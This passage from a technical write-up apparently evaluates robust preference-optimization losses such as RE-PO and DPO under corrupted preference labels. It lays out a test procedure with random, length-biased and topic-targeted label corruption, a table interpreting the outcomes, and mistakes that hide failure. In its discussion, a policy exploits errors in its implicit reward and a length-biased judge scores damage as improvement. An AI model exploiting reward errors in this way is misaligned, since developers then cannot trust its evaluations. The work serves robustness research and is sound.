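These datasets don't identify annotators, so RE-PO estimated one flip rate for all the labels. The seven-point gain on Mistral-7B depends heavily on the starting reliability, which was set to 0.9. With 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the win rate is between 30.9% and 31.4%. The main result uses the value that did best on this same benchmark, so the gain on new prompts is likely to be smaller.

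On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, RE-PO raised the same measure from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. These gains are evidence that RE-PO helps with real human labels, but they don't show how much corruption it can withstand. In a separate experiment with a half-billion-parameter model, Cao and colleagues added label errors at known rates. The estimated reliabilities followed the true ones closely, but the experiment didn't measure the quality of the resulting policies.

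### A procedure for testing a loss

Testing the theorems requires a known true reward, several kinds of corruption, and enough data to show whether the error levels off above zero. The following procedure provides all three.

1. Choose an existing reward model to serve as r*, and draw the honest labels from the Bradley–Terry model. Keep the close pairs. When the higher reward always wins, as in most of the experiments above, the data contain no honest disagreement and outliers are easy to spot.
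2. Before adding any corruption, set aside a validation set and a test set with clean labels and separate prompts.
3. Corrupt the training labels at rates such as 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and keep an uncorrupted copy. At each rate α, make three versions. In the first, reverse each label with probability α. In the second, replace each label with probability α by a vote for the longer response. In the third, reverse all the labels on topics that make up a share α of the data.
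4. Train each method on the same corrupted copies at several dataset sizes, for instance 2,500, 10,000 and 40,000 pairs, and repeat every setting with at least five seeds.
5. Measure the suboptimality gap with r*. A suitable comparison policy keeps the best eighth of the reference policy's responses, which gives a concentrability coefficient of 8. Plot the gap against n for each α, and against α at the largest n, for each topic as well as on average.

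With four methods, this comes to 780 training runs, so it makes sense to run the whole grid on a small model and repeat only the most informative settings on a large one. Five seeds per method are enough to detect only large differences. In the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment, the standard deviation between seeds was about 2.5 points, so the difference between two methods had a standard error of 1.6 points. Detecting a one-point difference at two standard errors would take about 50 seeds per method. Using the same seeds and prompts for every method can reduce the number of seeds needed.

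| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The gap halves whenever n quadruples, at every α | The method corrects this kind of corruption, or n is still too small to show the floor |
| The gap levels off, and halving α halves the floor | The floor is linear in α, as in the bound for SquareχPO |
| The gap levels off, and halving α lowers the floor by only about 29% | The floor grows like √α, which can happen when the corruption targets one kind of response |
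| The gap levels off even with clean labels | The policy class, the optimizer or β is the limit, and corruption is not the main problem |
| The gap grows with n | The penalty is probably too weak, and the policy exploits errors in its implicit reward |
| The method resists random flips but not votes for the longer response | It relies on errors cancelling between the two responses |
| One topic fails and the others don't | The corruption stayed local; if the topic has its own features, no loss could have prevented the failure |

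In the third version, the average gap is linear in α even if the method gets the corrupted topics completely wrong. This failure is visible only in the plots for single topics.

### Mistakes that hide failure

Tuning on corrupted validation labels selects the wrong policy when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose every pair has an obvious winner, and a tenth of the pairs belong to a topic whose labels are reversed in both the training and validation sets. A policy that is right everywhere scores 90% on this validation set, while a policy that learned the reversal scores 100%. On clean labels, the first policy scores 100% and the second 90%. Testing with random flips doesn't reveal this problem, because flipping each label with probability η < 1/2 multiplies all expected differences in accuracy by 1−2η, which leaves the expected order of the policies unchanged.

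A model can have a good average win rate even when it has learned almost nothing about preferences. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, DPO with 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped ranked test pairs barely better than chance, yet it still beat the starting model in 64% of comparisons. On HH Golden, by contrast, ranking accuracy was still 93.5% with 10% of the labels flipped, but the win rate had fallen from 87% to 34%. A test should therefore measure both ranking accuracy and win rate, and ideally the true reward as well.

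A language model used as a judge may share the bias of the corrupted labels. If it favours long answers, it will score the damage from a length-biased label source as an improvement. A second judge and a correction for length help, but scoring with a known true reward r* avoids the problem, provided that r* doesn't favour length.

Clean labels can also enter through the starting model. Zhou et al. and Weng et al. fine-tuned GPT2-large on the true winners before corrupting the preference labels, so the model had already learned from the correct answers. In a realistic test, the fine-tuning data would either come from elsewhere or contain the same errors.

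Some tests give a method information that a developer wouldn't have, such as the true flip rate. Tests of a loss that needs this rate should also use wrong values, such as half and twice the true one. Tests of a method that estimates the label errors should include at least one error pattern that its error model can't express.
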